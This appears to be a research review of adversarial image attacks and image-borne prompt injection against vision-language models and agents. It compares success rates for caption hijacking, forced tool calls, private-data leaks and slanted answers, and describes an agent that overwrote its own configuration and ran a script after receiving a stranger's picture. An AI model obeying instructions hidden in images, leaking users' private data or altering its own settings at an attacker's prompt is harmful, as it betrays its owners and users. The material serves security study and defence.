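Most of the attacks that do work on commercial assistants use open vision encoders to match an image's features to those of a target picture, without using the language model. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) credits Zhao and colleagues with pioneering this approach for vision-language models in 2023. In *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) refined it with FOA-Attack, which matches the features of individual patches as well as a summary of the whole picture. FOA-Attack and a similar method, M-Attack, both compute a new perturbation for every picture.

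Lu and colleagues, whose paper has also circulated as *Make Anything Match Your Target*, chose 100 target photographs. For each target, they used several open vision encoders and 20 ordinary pictures to compute one reusable perturbation with a budget of 16/255. They then added it to 30 pictures they had not used to compute it. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 captioned the altered pictures and the targets. An AI judge rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success.

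The table shows success rates on the pictures used to compute each perturbation ("own") and on new pictures ("new"). The older universal method is adapted from the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced for classifiers.

| Method | GPT-4o, own | GPT-4o, new | Gemini 2.0, own | Gemini 2.0, new | Claude, own | Claude, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 93.0% | 3.3% | 85.4% | 3.1% | 18.0% | 2.6% |
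| M-Attack | 91.2% | 3.4% | 80.3% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Older universal method | 66.7% | 38.0% | 61.3% | 36.8% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | 85.5% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 56.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

FOA-Attack had the highest success rate on GPT-4o when it could compute a perturbation for each picture, but those perturbations worked only 3.3% of the time on other pictures. That low rate also suggests that unrelated pictures rarely pass the test by chance, so luck explains little of the 61.7%. An attacker who wants a reusable pattern therefore has to accept a success rate on GPT-4o about a third lower than FOA-Attack's per-picture rate.

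On Claude, the universal perturbations did better than FOA-Attack even on FOA-Attack's own pictures, by 25.0% to 18.0%. A perturbation made for one picture is only guaranteed to do at least as well as a shared one on the models the attacker uses to compute it. Training a perturbation on many pictures may help it work on a closed model by making it less likely to depend on accidental features of a single picture.

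Perturbations computed from more pictures worked better on new ones. A perturbation computed from two pictures succeeded on GPT-4o 95% of the time when applied to those two and 9% of the time when applied to new ones. With ten pictures, the figures were 87% and 42.3%. Success on new pictures was still rising at 20, the most that Lu and colleagues tried, so the method may be able to exceed 61.7%.

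A similarity of 0.3 is a low threshold. The average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.27 across all trials with new pictures. Even if every failed attempt scored zero, the successful ones can't have averaged much more than 0.44. Lu and colleagues also checked the captions for three keywords describing each target. On new pictures, GPT-4o mentioned at least one of them 52.0% of the time, at least two 34.5% of the time, and all three 9.9% of the time. Claude mentioned all three 2.2% of the time.

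If the target were a cat asleep on a red sofa, GPT-4o would often mention a cat but seldom describe the whole scene. Part of the shortfall is due to the strict test, since FOA-Attack produced all three keywords only 20.1% of the time on its own pictures. Still, the perturbation gives an attacker much more control over a caption's general subject than over its details.

Lu and colleagues tested these perturbations only on captioning. As with other feature-matching attacks, the effect probably carries over to other questions, but it could weaken if a user asks about something that is still recognisable, such as large text in the original picture.

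### Steering images on other models

VISOR++ follows up on the steering images that Phute and Balakrishnan made for individual models, and tests whether changes in behaviour transfer. The researchers computed each image on LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 together, with no limit on how much the pixels could change, then tried the images on seven other models. The table shows how far, in points out of 100, images meant to reduce each behaviour moved its score. The baseline is a plain grey picture for the first two models and a random image for the rest.

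| Model | Refusal | Response to shutdown | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (used in the computation) | −29.0 | −15.8 | −6.8 |
| Idefics2 (used in the computation) | −23.0 | −8.6 | −17.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | −4.8 | −1.3 | +2.2 |
| LLaVA-Llama-3 | −2.7 | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | −0.7 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.7 | −7.6 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4V | −2.6 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
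| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

The effect on refusal, which matters most for jailbreaks, nearly disappeared. The refusal rate changed by 0.7 points on GPT-4 Turbo, about one of the 128 answers, and did not change on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

GPT-4 Turbo's scores changed more on the other two behaviours. The drop of 7.0 points in sycophancy is only three or four answers out of 50 and could easily be chance. The drop of 7.6 points on the shutdown questions is about 23 answers out of 300, which is harder to attribute to chance. Nearly all the changes in the table also go in the intended direction, which would be unlikely if the images had no effect on models they weren't built on. Images meant to strengthen the behaviours did worse, moving scores in the intended direction only on the two GPT-4 models.

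The researchers couldn't see the probabilities inside commercial models, so they counted how many answers showed each behaviour. A shift in probability too small to change an answer would not show up in this count, so the zeros for Claude don't rule out a slight influence. Phute and Balakrishnan describe the transfer as weak and suggest that computing the images on more models could strengthen it. Experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because using eight models instead of one did not help their jailbreaks transfer unless the models were near-copies.

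### Changing what a model sees and how it behaves

A likely reason for the difference is that developers train all these models to recognise the same things. Any useful vision-language model has to describe a cat as a cat, so its connecting network must learn to pass that information to the language model, in whatever form the model stores it. If several open encoders represent an altered photograph as a cat, a closed encoder trained on similar pictures and captions may well do the same, and the rest of the assistant will then describe a cat.

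No developer trains a connecting network to turn a picture into a disposition to comply with every request, so a jailbreaker has to find pixels that happen to produce the right vectors in one model. The same pixels may produce something meaningless in another. This would explain why an attack can fail on a second model even when it has the same vision encoder and language model as the first.

No experiment has tested this account directly. The studies differ in the attacker's goal, but also in how much they allowed pixels to change, which models they attacked and how strictly they judged success. Lu and colleagues counted loosely similar captions as successes, while Schaeffer and colleagues required answers that were both harmful and useful. A fairer comparison would build both kinds of image on the same open models and test them on the same assistants.

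Attacks that only aim to change what an assistant sees can also fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted most of the perturbations that worked on GPT-4o, including those made for individual pictures. This may be because its vision encoder differs more from the open ones, but Anthropic has not published the encoder's design. Still, the images in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* misled the later Claude Opus 4.6.

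### How recent the evidence is

The evidence on behaviour comes from older models. Schaeffer and colleagues worked with open models built on language models such as Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The commercial models in the VISOR++ tests date from 2023 and 2024.

The evidence on perception is somewhat newer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 came out in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Lu and colleagues refer to an appendix with results for GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, but neither posted version includes it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* has the most recent targets, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of these studies covers a model released in the second half of 2026.

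Newer models could be easier or harder targets. Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. If that continues, jailbreak images that work on only one model today may begin to work on others. But a company that trains its own vision encoder on private data may end up with one that is less similar to the open encoders attackers rely on.

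## Can the attacker dictate exact words or actions?

An attacker with access to an open model's weights can hide a pattern in a picture that makes the model write an exact sentence or a short program. Commercial assistants have proved much harder to control this way. When researchers tried to make recent ones produce exact output, hidden patterns almost always failed, and the attacks that worked used text in the picture that the assistant could read.

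Altering a picture so that a model responds differently is easier than making the model produce the exact words or action the attacker chose. Many results fall in between. For example, the perturbations of Lu and colleagues often made GPT-4o mention something from the target picture but seldom made it describe the whole scene.

### Why exact output is hard to force

Some attacks don't need exact wording, since an assistant that mistakes one product for another can mislead a buyer however it phrases its answer. But a web address with one wrong letter leads to a different site or to none, and a payment to an account number with one wrong digit never reaches the attacker. Tool calls, the commands an agent issues to send an email or move money, require even more precision. In *Repeat-After-Me*, a study from UC Berkeley and Meta, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out that the model must produce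 the call in its own special format, with the right function name and arguments. The tool doesn't run if the model only describes the call or writes Python code for it.

A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 150,000²⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁰³, possible outputs of 20 tokens, while a typical image classifier has perhaps a thousand labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why targeted attacks transfer between classifiers but not between vision-language models. The number of outputs can't be the whole explanation, though, because a user can get almost any of them just by asking for it.

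The attacker's difficulty is that the target has to win at every token. A language model gives each possible next token a score and, if it isn't sampling at random, writes the one with the highest. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, express this as a margin for each target token *tᵢ*:

Δ*ᵢ* = ℓ( *tᵢ* ) − max ℓ( *t* ),

where ℓ is the score and the maximum covers every other token *t*. The model writes the whole target only if all the margins are positive. A description can survive a few negative ones, since there are many ways to say that a picture shows a cat. An account number can't survive any.

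The user's question pulls the other way. If someone asks how old a castle is, the highest scores normally go to tokens that begin an answer about its age, and the attacker's pattern has to overcome that preference. A different question changes the scores again. Wang and colleagues estimate how much this matters from the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. If the question changes from *p* to *p*′, then

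| Δ*ᵢ*( *p*′ ) − Δ*ᵢ*( *p* ) | ≤ *C* · Σ*q* *A_q*,

where *A_q* is the attention that goes to word *q* of the question and *C* is a constant. The less attention the question gets, the less a new question can upset the attacker's sentence. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear over small changes, so the formula is a guide and not a guarantee.

### Exact words with access to the weights

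Wang and colleagues used this idea to build an attack that both makes the target text likely and shifts attention from the question to the picture. They tested it with a budget of 16/255 on five target texts, from a single word to a 17-word sentence, and counted a success only if the answer matched the target character for character. The table compares it with an ordinary attack that only makes the target text likely. "Same" means the question used to compute the image, and "unrelated" means a question about another picture.

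| Model | Ordinary, same | Ordinary, reworded | Ordinary, unrelated | New, same | New, reworded | New, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% | 83.1% | 29.6% | 98.0% | 89.0% | 64.5% |

On InternVL-2.5, the ordinary attack nearly always worked with the original question but hardly ever with an unrelated one. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* describes a search method that forced exact text in about 90% of trials when the question stayed the same. With unrelated questions on InternVL-2.5, that method succeeded only 0.1% of the time, even less often than the ordinary attack. A high success rate with a known question is therefore weak evidence that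 an attack will work when a stranger asks something else.

The shift in attention accounts for most of the improvement. In a separate test with one target sentence, the full method succeeded on 99.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 14.0% without the attention term.

A user would probably notice if an assistant answered everything with the same sentence. An agent is a more promising target for a fixed output, because it acts on what it writes and its user may not check every step. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent that uses screenshots to operate a Windows computer and runs on an open Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters. They hid a pattern in about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a picture on a social media page. The pattern was designed to make the agent write a complete program, 33 tokens long in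 one version and 52 in the other. The shorter program overloaded the computer's memory and the longer one opened a website.

Patches computed for one task and one screen often worked with other tasks but never on another screen. Aichberger and colleagues then computed patches across 12 tasks and 12 screens. When the model always chose its likeliest token, these patches produced the exact program every time, even with tasks and screens not used to compute them. With random sampling, the rate was between 75% and 90%. Even without random sampling, the rate fell when the agent came across the patch partway through a task, to 67% for the shorter program and 42% for the longer one on new screens.

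An attacker who has the target model's weights can use one hidden pattern to force an exact action across many tasks and screens. A patch computed on three versions of Llama 3.2 worked on all three but failed on a fourth version from the same family.

### Disturbed answers without the attacker's words

*VisInject* measured disturbance and dictation separately on the same answers and found a very large gap between them. The researchers chose seven target phrases, including a web address, an advertisement and a request for the user's card number. They added computed patterns to seven pictures and asked four small open models 15 harmless questions about each. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair about the original picture and the other about the altered version.

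A program compared the two texts and counted the answer as disturbed if their similarity was below 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the patterns disturbed 66.4% of answers. A language model also judged each pair and found a substantial or complete change in 46.6%. It found some trace of the attacker's target in only 50 answers (0.756%). Of these, 31 contained loosely related fragments, 17 contained something of the same kind as the target, and 2 (0.030% of all answers) contained the target in the attacker's own words.

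| Model | Pairs | Disturbed (program) | Changed substantially (judge) | Any trace of the target | Attacker's own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 20 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 23 | 0 |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | 0 |

An answer that only resembles the target may not give the attacker what they want. When the target was a request for a card number, DeepSeek-VL described a shipping bill as a payment receipt and listed an account number and a bank that were not on it. In another case, a model gave an email address, but not the attacker's. Neither answer would bring the attacker a card number or an email. The clearest success came when a user asked Qwen2.5-VL to extract all the text from a screenshot of computer code. The answer included the attacker's web address but left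 out the word "visit", which was part of the target phrase.

BLIP-2 makes up a third of the pairs and distorts the totals. According to the appendix, it repeated the question whichever picture it received, so it would appear immune to any attack image. *VisInject* nevertheless presents BLIP-2's score of zero as a sign that the model's design may resist such attacks. Without BLIP-2, the patterns disturbed about 99.5% of answers and left a trace of the target in 1.1%. *VisInject* also reports that disturbance rose from 50% to 66% and then 75% as the number of models used to compute the image went from two to three to four. This is almost exactly what would happen if BLIP-2's answers never changed and made up a half, a third and then a quarter of the total.

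The disturbance figures probably overstate the attack's effect. A model can word an answer differently after any small change to a picture, and the paper does not compare the attack with random noise of the same strength. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the program counted every answer as disturbed, while the judge found a substantial change in only 56%.

The figures for the target may be somewhat too low, because the judge missed a few partial successes that Claude Opus 4.7 identified. The researchers, who call Claude a "human" labeller, compared the two on 110 pairs. Even if the true number of traces were three times as high, it would be less than 4% of the answers from the three models that responded to the picture.

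A more serious limit is that the attack loses part of its target in the second of its two stages. In the first stage, the researchers used Rahmatullaev and colleagues' method to compute an image that pushes the models towards the target phrase. This image doesn't look like a photograph, so in the second stage a ready-made network converted it into a faint pattern that they could add to any picture. The network works from the image's CLIP features, which capture the general content of a picture better than exact wording, so a general idea like "payment details" can survive the conversion even when "card number" does not.

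*VisInject* therefore shows that this particular attack changes a model's answers far more often than it delivers the attacker's message, so the rate of changed answers can't be used as the rate of delivered messages. Faint patterns can still dictate text, as the direct attacks in *Image Hijacks* and *Attention Hijacking* did more than 90% of the time on some open models. *VisInject* also tried its best image once on GPT-4o, which noticed distortion, read the code correctly and did not mention the web address. The session was not recorded, and a single attempt is weak evidence either way.

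### Hidden instructions against commercial assistants

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to get particular sentences out of assistants whose weights they didn't have. Their method combines two kinds of attack that researchers usually treat separately. It prints the target words very faintly on the picture, then adds a computed perturbation that moves the picture's features, as measured by open CLIP models, towards those of the words and of a picture of the words. The faint text and the perturbation together stay within 16/255.

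The researchers tested the images on two tasks, with 100 pictures each. In the first, the user asked for a caption and the target answer was a short recommendation, such as one to search for an academic conference's website. In the second, the user asked a multiple-choice science question and the target answer was "None of the above". A language model scored how similar each answer was to the target, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. The table also gives the average score over all trials.

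| Assistant | Caption, success | Caption, average score | Multiple choice, success | Multiple choice, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.34 | 82% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.25 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.35 | 79% | 0.79 |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.03 | 2% | 0.02 |

Ding and colleagues say their criterion requires the exact target sentence, but a threshold of 0.3 is far looser than that. Even if every failed caption scored zero, the successful ones averaged at most about 0.47, so most of them presumably mentioned the recommendation without reproducing it. An answer such as "the image contains faint text about a conference website" might well pass, although it would warn the user instead of deceiving them.

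The multiple-choice results are much more precise, with successful answers scoring close to 1. But "None of the above" is a stock phrase and a natural reply to a multiple-choice question, so the user's question does little to steer the model away from it. These results show that a hidden pattern can make the model give a plausible short answer, but they are weak evidence that it can make the model insert an arbitrary web address.

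Removing the faint text lowered success on GPT-4o captions from 74% to 54%, so the attack depends partly on the assistant's ability to read. The text did little by itself unless the user asked whether the picture contained any. The method also needs a new computation for each picture, so the attack is not universal across pictures. In a larger test with 1,000 pictures, success was 65% on GPT-4o, 54% on GPT-5 and 73% on Gemini 2.5, so the first results were probably not luck.

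Chen and colleagues then retested the method on newer models with a stricter definition of success. They used 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question about its contents. The attacker's two goals were to make the model reveal a particular fact from an invented user profile that it had standing instructions to keep private, and to make it issue one exact tool call with arguments the attacker chose.

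Across the six models in the study, Ding and colleagues' method leaked private data in at most 1% of trials and produced the right tool call in at most 10%. The tool-call rate was highest on Gemini 3.1 Pro and zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The drop has several possible causes, and the study can't separate them. The models were newer, the targets were longer, and only a working tool call counted as a success. The method also computes its patterns at the low resolution that CLIP accepts, which suits photographs better than scanned pages.

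Resolution is unlikely to be the only problem. Chen and colleagues tested two other attacks that compute an image on open models and rely on it transferring to other models. One used CLIP models, like the method of Ding and colleagues. They built the other themselves, using three open vision-language models that accept large pictures, and optimised directly for the attacker's exact text. They let both attacks change the pixels without limit, so the changes did not have to be hidden. Both attacks scored 0% on every model for both goals.

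### A readable line that did work

Writing a malicious instruction on the picture in plain language did only a little better. It produced the tool call the attacker wanted in 18% of trials on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9% on GPT-5.5 and none on Claude Opus 4.7. These models can read the text, but they may treat it as part of the document rather than as an instruction. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers train models less to follow instructions in images than instructions in typed text.

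One attack adds a short readable line to the picture. The line presents the output the attacker wants instead of arguing for a new task, so the model only has to copy it and can still answer the user's question afterwards. When the attacker wants private data, which they don't know in advance, the line supplies only the beginning of an answer and the model completes it. A second language model then repeatedly rewrites the line based on the responses of the model under attack.

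| Model | Tool call, method of Ding and colleagues | Tool call, plain-language instruction | Tool call, refined line | Private data, refined line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 18% | 85% | 99% |

The last two columns cover the same models and kind of attack, so comparing them shows how much the success rate falls when the attacker needs an exact output. A leak counts however the model phrases it, but a tool call must be correct in every detail. On GPT-5.5, requiring an exact tool call cut the success rate by more than half. On three open models, the refined line produced the exact call in 85% to 100% of trials.

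Refinement mattered most on the two most resistant models. A first attempt, before any rewriting, succeeded in 4% of trials on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% on GPT-5.5. Successful attacks took a median of 17 rounds on Claude Opus 4.7, 12 on GPT-5.5 and one on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search could send the model up to 1,600 queries for each picture.

The 47% is therefore the share of the 100 goals for which the search found a picture that worked when the question was known, not the chance that a planted picture will work on a stranger. Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring that chance by moving each refined line to a different document with a different question. The lines then produced the exact tool call in 30% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lines refined on Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 20% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

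These rates are well below the original rates but far above the 0% for the two attacks with unlimited pixel changes. Readable text probably transfers better for the same reason as changes in what a model sees, since every developer trains models to read.

The tests may overstate the danger to some agents. The researchers sent each picture as part of the user's message, but an agent often receives pictures from a tool, such as a web browser. The researchers expect the attack to work less well in that case, because developers train models to give tool results less authority than user messages. Simple defences also reduced the attack's success, though unevenly.

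### From a tool call to a real agent

Chen and colleagues also attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to chat services such as Discord. Its standing instructions warn the model not to follow orders in messages from strangers. The attacker was a stranger in the chat channel who could send text and pictures. The goal was to make the agent produce an exact tool call that overwrites one of its own configuration files, without writing anything else that might alert its owner.

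In a simulation of the agent, text messages alone succeeded in 32% of trials on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on GPT-5.5, even after extensive refinement. A message combined with a refined picture succeeded in 100% of trials on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% on GPT-5.5. The picture clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have worked without the message.

The researchers then sent one of these pictures and a message to a real copy of OpenClaw running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, isolated from outside services and given invented data. The agent changed its configuration file as the attacker wanted. Because it reads that file whenever it starts, the change could outlast the conversation. After a follow-up message, the agent downloaded and ran a script. This demonstration shows that using a picture to trigger an exact tool call can lead to control over what an agent does next, but a single demonstration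 can't establish how often this would happen.

### Stealth against precision

According to Ding and colleagues, perturbations are hard for people to see but give the attacker little control over the wording, while written instructions allow precise control but are easy to spot. Their own method was meant to combine stealth with precise control, but the retest suggests that it does not do so for tool calls on recent models.

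An older experiment shows the same tension within readable text. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make GPT-4 Turbo output a fixed string instead of describing a photograph. Their 12 instructions succeeded 73% to 100% of the time when written in bright, plainly visible letters. When they coloured the letters to blend into the background, the best version succeeded 64% of the time. The test was easy for the attacker, since the user asked no question and the string was only a few letters long.

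Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off on newer models by changing only the appearance of their line. The table gives the rate of exact tool calls.

| Appearance of the line | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest contrast, full size | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Medium contrast | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| Almost the colour of the page | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Highest contrast, smallest text | 7% | 5% | 76% |

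On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, an attacker without the weights has to choose between text that is hard to see and text that is more likely to work. The faintest line never produced the tool call, and an attentive person could read the version that worked best. An attacker who refined the wording specifically for faint text might do better.

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed little trade-off between stealth and precision, as its rate fell only from 85% to 77% when the line almost matched the page. The trade-off therefore depends on the gap between what people notice and what the model reads and acts on. If developers make their models better at reading faint text without also training them to ignore instructions in it, attackers could gain stealth without losing precision or having to compute a perturbation.

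## What harm could an attacker do with such an image?

An adversarial image can do damage even if the attacker controls very little of the assistant's answer, because some harms require only a wrong impression of a picture. Other harms, such as emptying someone's bank account, require an agent to issue an exact command.

### Influence over what people believe

An attacker who wants to change opinions can alter the slant of an assistant's answer while leaving the facts mostly alone. The attacker adds a pattern to an ordinary picture, such as a chart or news photograph, and posts it. Anyone who then asks an assistant to explain the picture gets an answer with the attacker's slant. Because the answer is still relevant to the question, the user has little reason to suspect anything.

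Zhang and colleagues showed LLaVA a chart of a falling share price and asked how the fall might affect investors' confidence. LLaVA said that confidence could suffer. When the image contained a pattern that encouraged a positive tone, LLaVA called the fall an opportunity to buy. In another example, LLaVA described the same armed men as a liberation army or as terrorists, depending on the pattern.

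The table shows how often answers had the property the researchers wanted, first with the clean picture and then with the altered one. Bitconnect is a cryptocurrency scheme that collapsed in 2018.

| Intended effect | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% → 44% | 13% → 41% | 11% → 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% → 33% | 3% → 5% | 26% → 18% |
| Republican bias | 0% → 45% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 27% |
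| Democratic bias | 0% → 38% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 37% |
| Promotion of Bitconnect | 0% → 51% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 49% |

Patterns meant to make answers negative barely affected LLaVA's answers and made InstructBLIP's less negative. Most of the other patterns worked in a substantial minority of answers, which could be enough for propaganda, since a propagandist doesn't need to reach every reader.

These are open models from 2023, and the slant did not carry over well to a commercial one. The researchers computed patterns on MiniGPT-4 and tried them on GPT-4o, choosing the most successful of ten versions of each. GPT-4o gave positive answers 23% of the time with the "positive" images and 28% with clean ones. The "negative" images raised the share of negative answers only from 5% to 6%. The "neutral" images worked better, raising the share of neutral answers from 67% to 83%.

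Commercial assistants are more vulnerable to a cruder deception that makes them describe something that isn't in the picture. Lu and colleagues' reusable perturbations caused GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 to do this in more than half of trials, by a loose measure. A dishonest seller could use such a perturbation to pass off a cheap product as an expensive one, and would only need to control the general idea of the assistant's description.

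None of this measures harm directly. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether people find the slanted answers plausible or persuasive, and a user who can see the picture may notice that the description is wrong.

### Visitors to a fraudulent website

A phisher could use such an image to make the assistant link to a site that steals passwords or sells something worthless. The victim asks an ordinary question, sees the address in an otherwise sensible answer and follows it because the assistant seems to recommend it. People are often taught in security training to distrust links from strangers, but this one appears to come from a tool they chose.

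The model must reproduce the attacker's address exactly. The best evidence that it can comes from Zhang and colleagues' link experiment, which had success rates of 22% to 31% on open models. Their "link" was a fixed placeholder, not a working address, and a program searched the answers for it. A real address could be longer and harder for the model to reproduce.

An attacker may be able to avoid this problem by promoting a name instead of a link, because a user who hears of a promising investment can find its website by searching for the name. On all three models, answers promoted Bitconnect more often than they included the link. Ding and colleagues' images similarly made commercial assistants recommend searching for a conference's website, though only by a loose measure of success.

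### Misread documents

Some attackers gain if software fails to read a document, even if they can't control what wrong answers it gives. For instance, a company that has to hand over records to a regulator might want them to be legible to people but useless to a program that searches them.

Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, hid their pattern in a visible watermark, which people expect to see on a document. They printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across each page and changed only the pixels inside the letters, which covered about 8% of the page. They asked two open models 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages. The table shows how many answers that were correct on clean pages became wrong.

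| Watermark | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| With random changes inside the letters | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| With computed changes inside the letters | 96.8% | 71.9% |

Random changes of about the same strength did little more damage than an ordinary watermark, so nearly all the damage must come from the computed pattern. Fifteen volunteers rated all the original text readable about 98% of the time, whether the watermark was ordinary or adversarial.

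The attacker needs access to the model's vision encoder and connecting network, but doesn't have to know what anyone will ask. Each altered page spoiled answers to every kind of question because the pattern disrupted the visual tokens. In MinerU2.5, a program that converts pages into structured text, the damage began at the stage that works out the layout. When the researchers restored the correct layout, the program recovered most of the text from altered pages. An early mistake can therefore ruin later steps that would otherwise have worked.

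To get paid, a fraudster needs the model to give a particular wrong answer. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) altered invoices so that a model would misreport their contents. In their scenario, a supplier submits an invoice with a small computed patch in one corner, software asks a model for a detail such as the amount due, and a payment agent acts on the false reply, at the expense of the company that pays. Checking whether anyone altered the file after it was sent would not help, because the supplier altered it beforehand.

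The attack assumes that the supplier knows the question, which is more realistic here than in a chat because accounting software may ask the same question about every invoice. The attacker then doesn't need an image that works across questions. This matters because Pintore and colleagues found that patterns meant to spoil answers to several questions did not carry over to new ones. They attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two open models with fewer than 300 million parameters each, and had full access to both. Their study shows that this kind of invoice fraud is possible in principle, but it is weak evidence that the fraud would work on a large commercial model.

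An attacker might similarly target an identity check. To get a bank to open an account in a false name, for example, the attacker would need the model to read a chosen name or date of birth, or to accept a photograph of the wrong person. Neither Han and colleagues nor Pintore and colleagues tested identity documents, and many identity checks also compare the document with databases that an image can't alter.

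With medical scans, any serious misreading could harm a patient, so an attacker might need little control. Getting the image into the system is harder, because the attacker would have to alter the scan before the model received it, perhaps as a hospital insider or as a patient making a false insurance claim. Medical researchers have studied the risk from injected instructions in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) and *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), but those findings don't establish how dangerous computed patterns would be.

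An attacker can also make a model answer wrongly about a set of pictures by altering only a few of them. In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who places adverts or posts pictures in online comments and can't control what else a model sees on the page. They computed two reusable patterns on one open model and added them to two pictures in each set. The patterns draw the model's attention away from the clean pictures and towards the altered ones. Across seven open models, the wrong-answer rate averaged 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier method.

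The score counts any wrong answer as a success for the attack, and a model that picked at random from four options would be wrong 75% of the time. The attack might therefore ruin a comparison of ten flats or ten job applicants, but the result gives no reason to think the attacker could choose the winner.

### Private information

Assistants often have access to information their users would not want to share, such as earlier messages, files or a personal profile. An adversarial image could make the assistant reveal some of it in an answer. Any wording would work for the attacker, since a home address is as useful in a sentence as in a list.

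The information must also reach the attacker, for example through a shared chat, a public reply or an agent that can send email. An answer that only the user sees reveals nothing to the attacker, so tests that count a leak as soon as the private fact appears in an answer measure only part of the attack.

Lines of readable text that Chen and colleagues had refined usually got commercial models to reveal private facts, while hidden patterns almost never did. The email command in *Image Hijacks* came closer to a complete theft because it included a way to send the data out, but the attack required access to LLaVA's weights. Aichberger and colleagues use the theft of private data to illustrate their attack on computer-operating agents, although the programs they tested did other things.

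### Actions by someone else's agent

An agent misled by an image can buy something or post a public review. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested this on a classifieds site, a forum and a shop built for experiments. The attacker is an ordinary seller or member who can change only one of their own pictures, which takes up less than 5% of the page. The victim has asked an agent to find or buy something.

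The researchers wrote 200 tasks with two kinds of goal. In some, the attack had to make the agent believe something false, for example about an item's colour or price. In others, it had to make the agent do something its user had not requested, such as putting the attacker's product in the basket or leaving a comment. The pixel changes were limited to 16/256.

The agent's design made a large difference. Some agents first pass each picture to a separate captioning model, which describes it for the main model. If the captioner is open, an attacker can compute a picture that makes it write a false caption of the attacker's choice, and the closed main model receives that caption as ordinary text.

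| Agent | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V with an open captioner | 67% |
| GPT-4o with an open captioner | 31% |
| GPT-4o writing its own captions | 19% |
| GPT-4o without captions | 10% |

With the open captioner, 92% of captions contained the attacker's false claim, but GPT-4o acted on it only 31% of the time. The last two rows involve no open component, so the researchers computed the images on CLIP models and relied on the attack transferring. These two results are some of the best evidence that a hidden pattern can change the behavior of an agent running entirely on a commercial model, although GPT-4o is now an old model.

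The rates apply to agents that have already reached the attacker's picture, on tasks that an agent had completed without an attack. They could be higher on a small screen. In a simplified test, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with a small picture on a large page where other text described the original item, and 55% of the time with a larger picture on a smaller page without such text.

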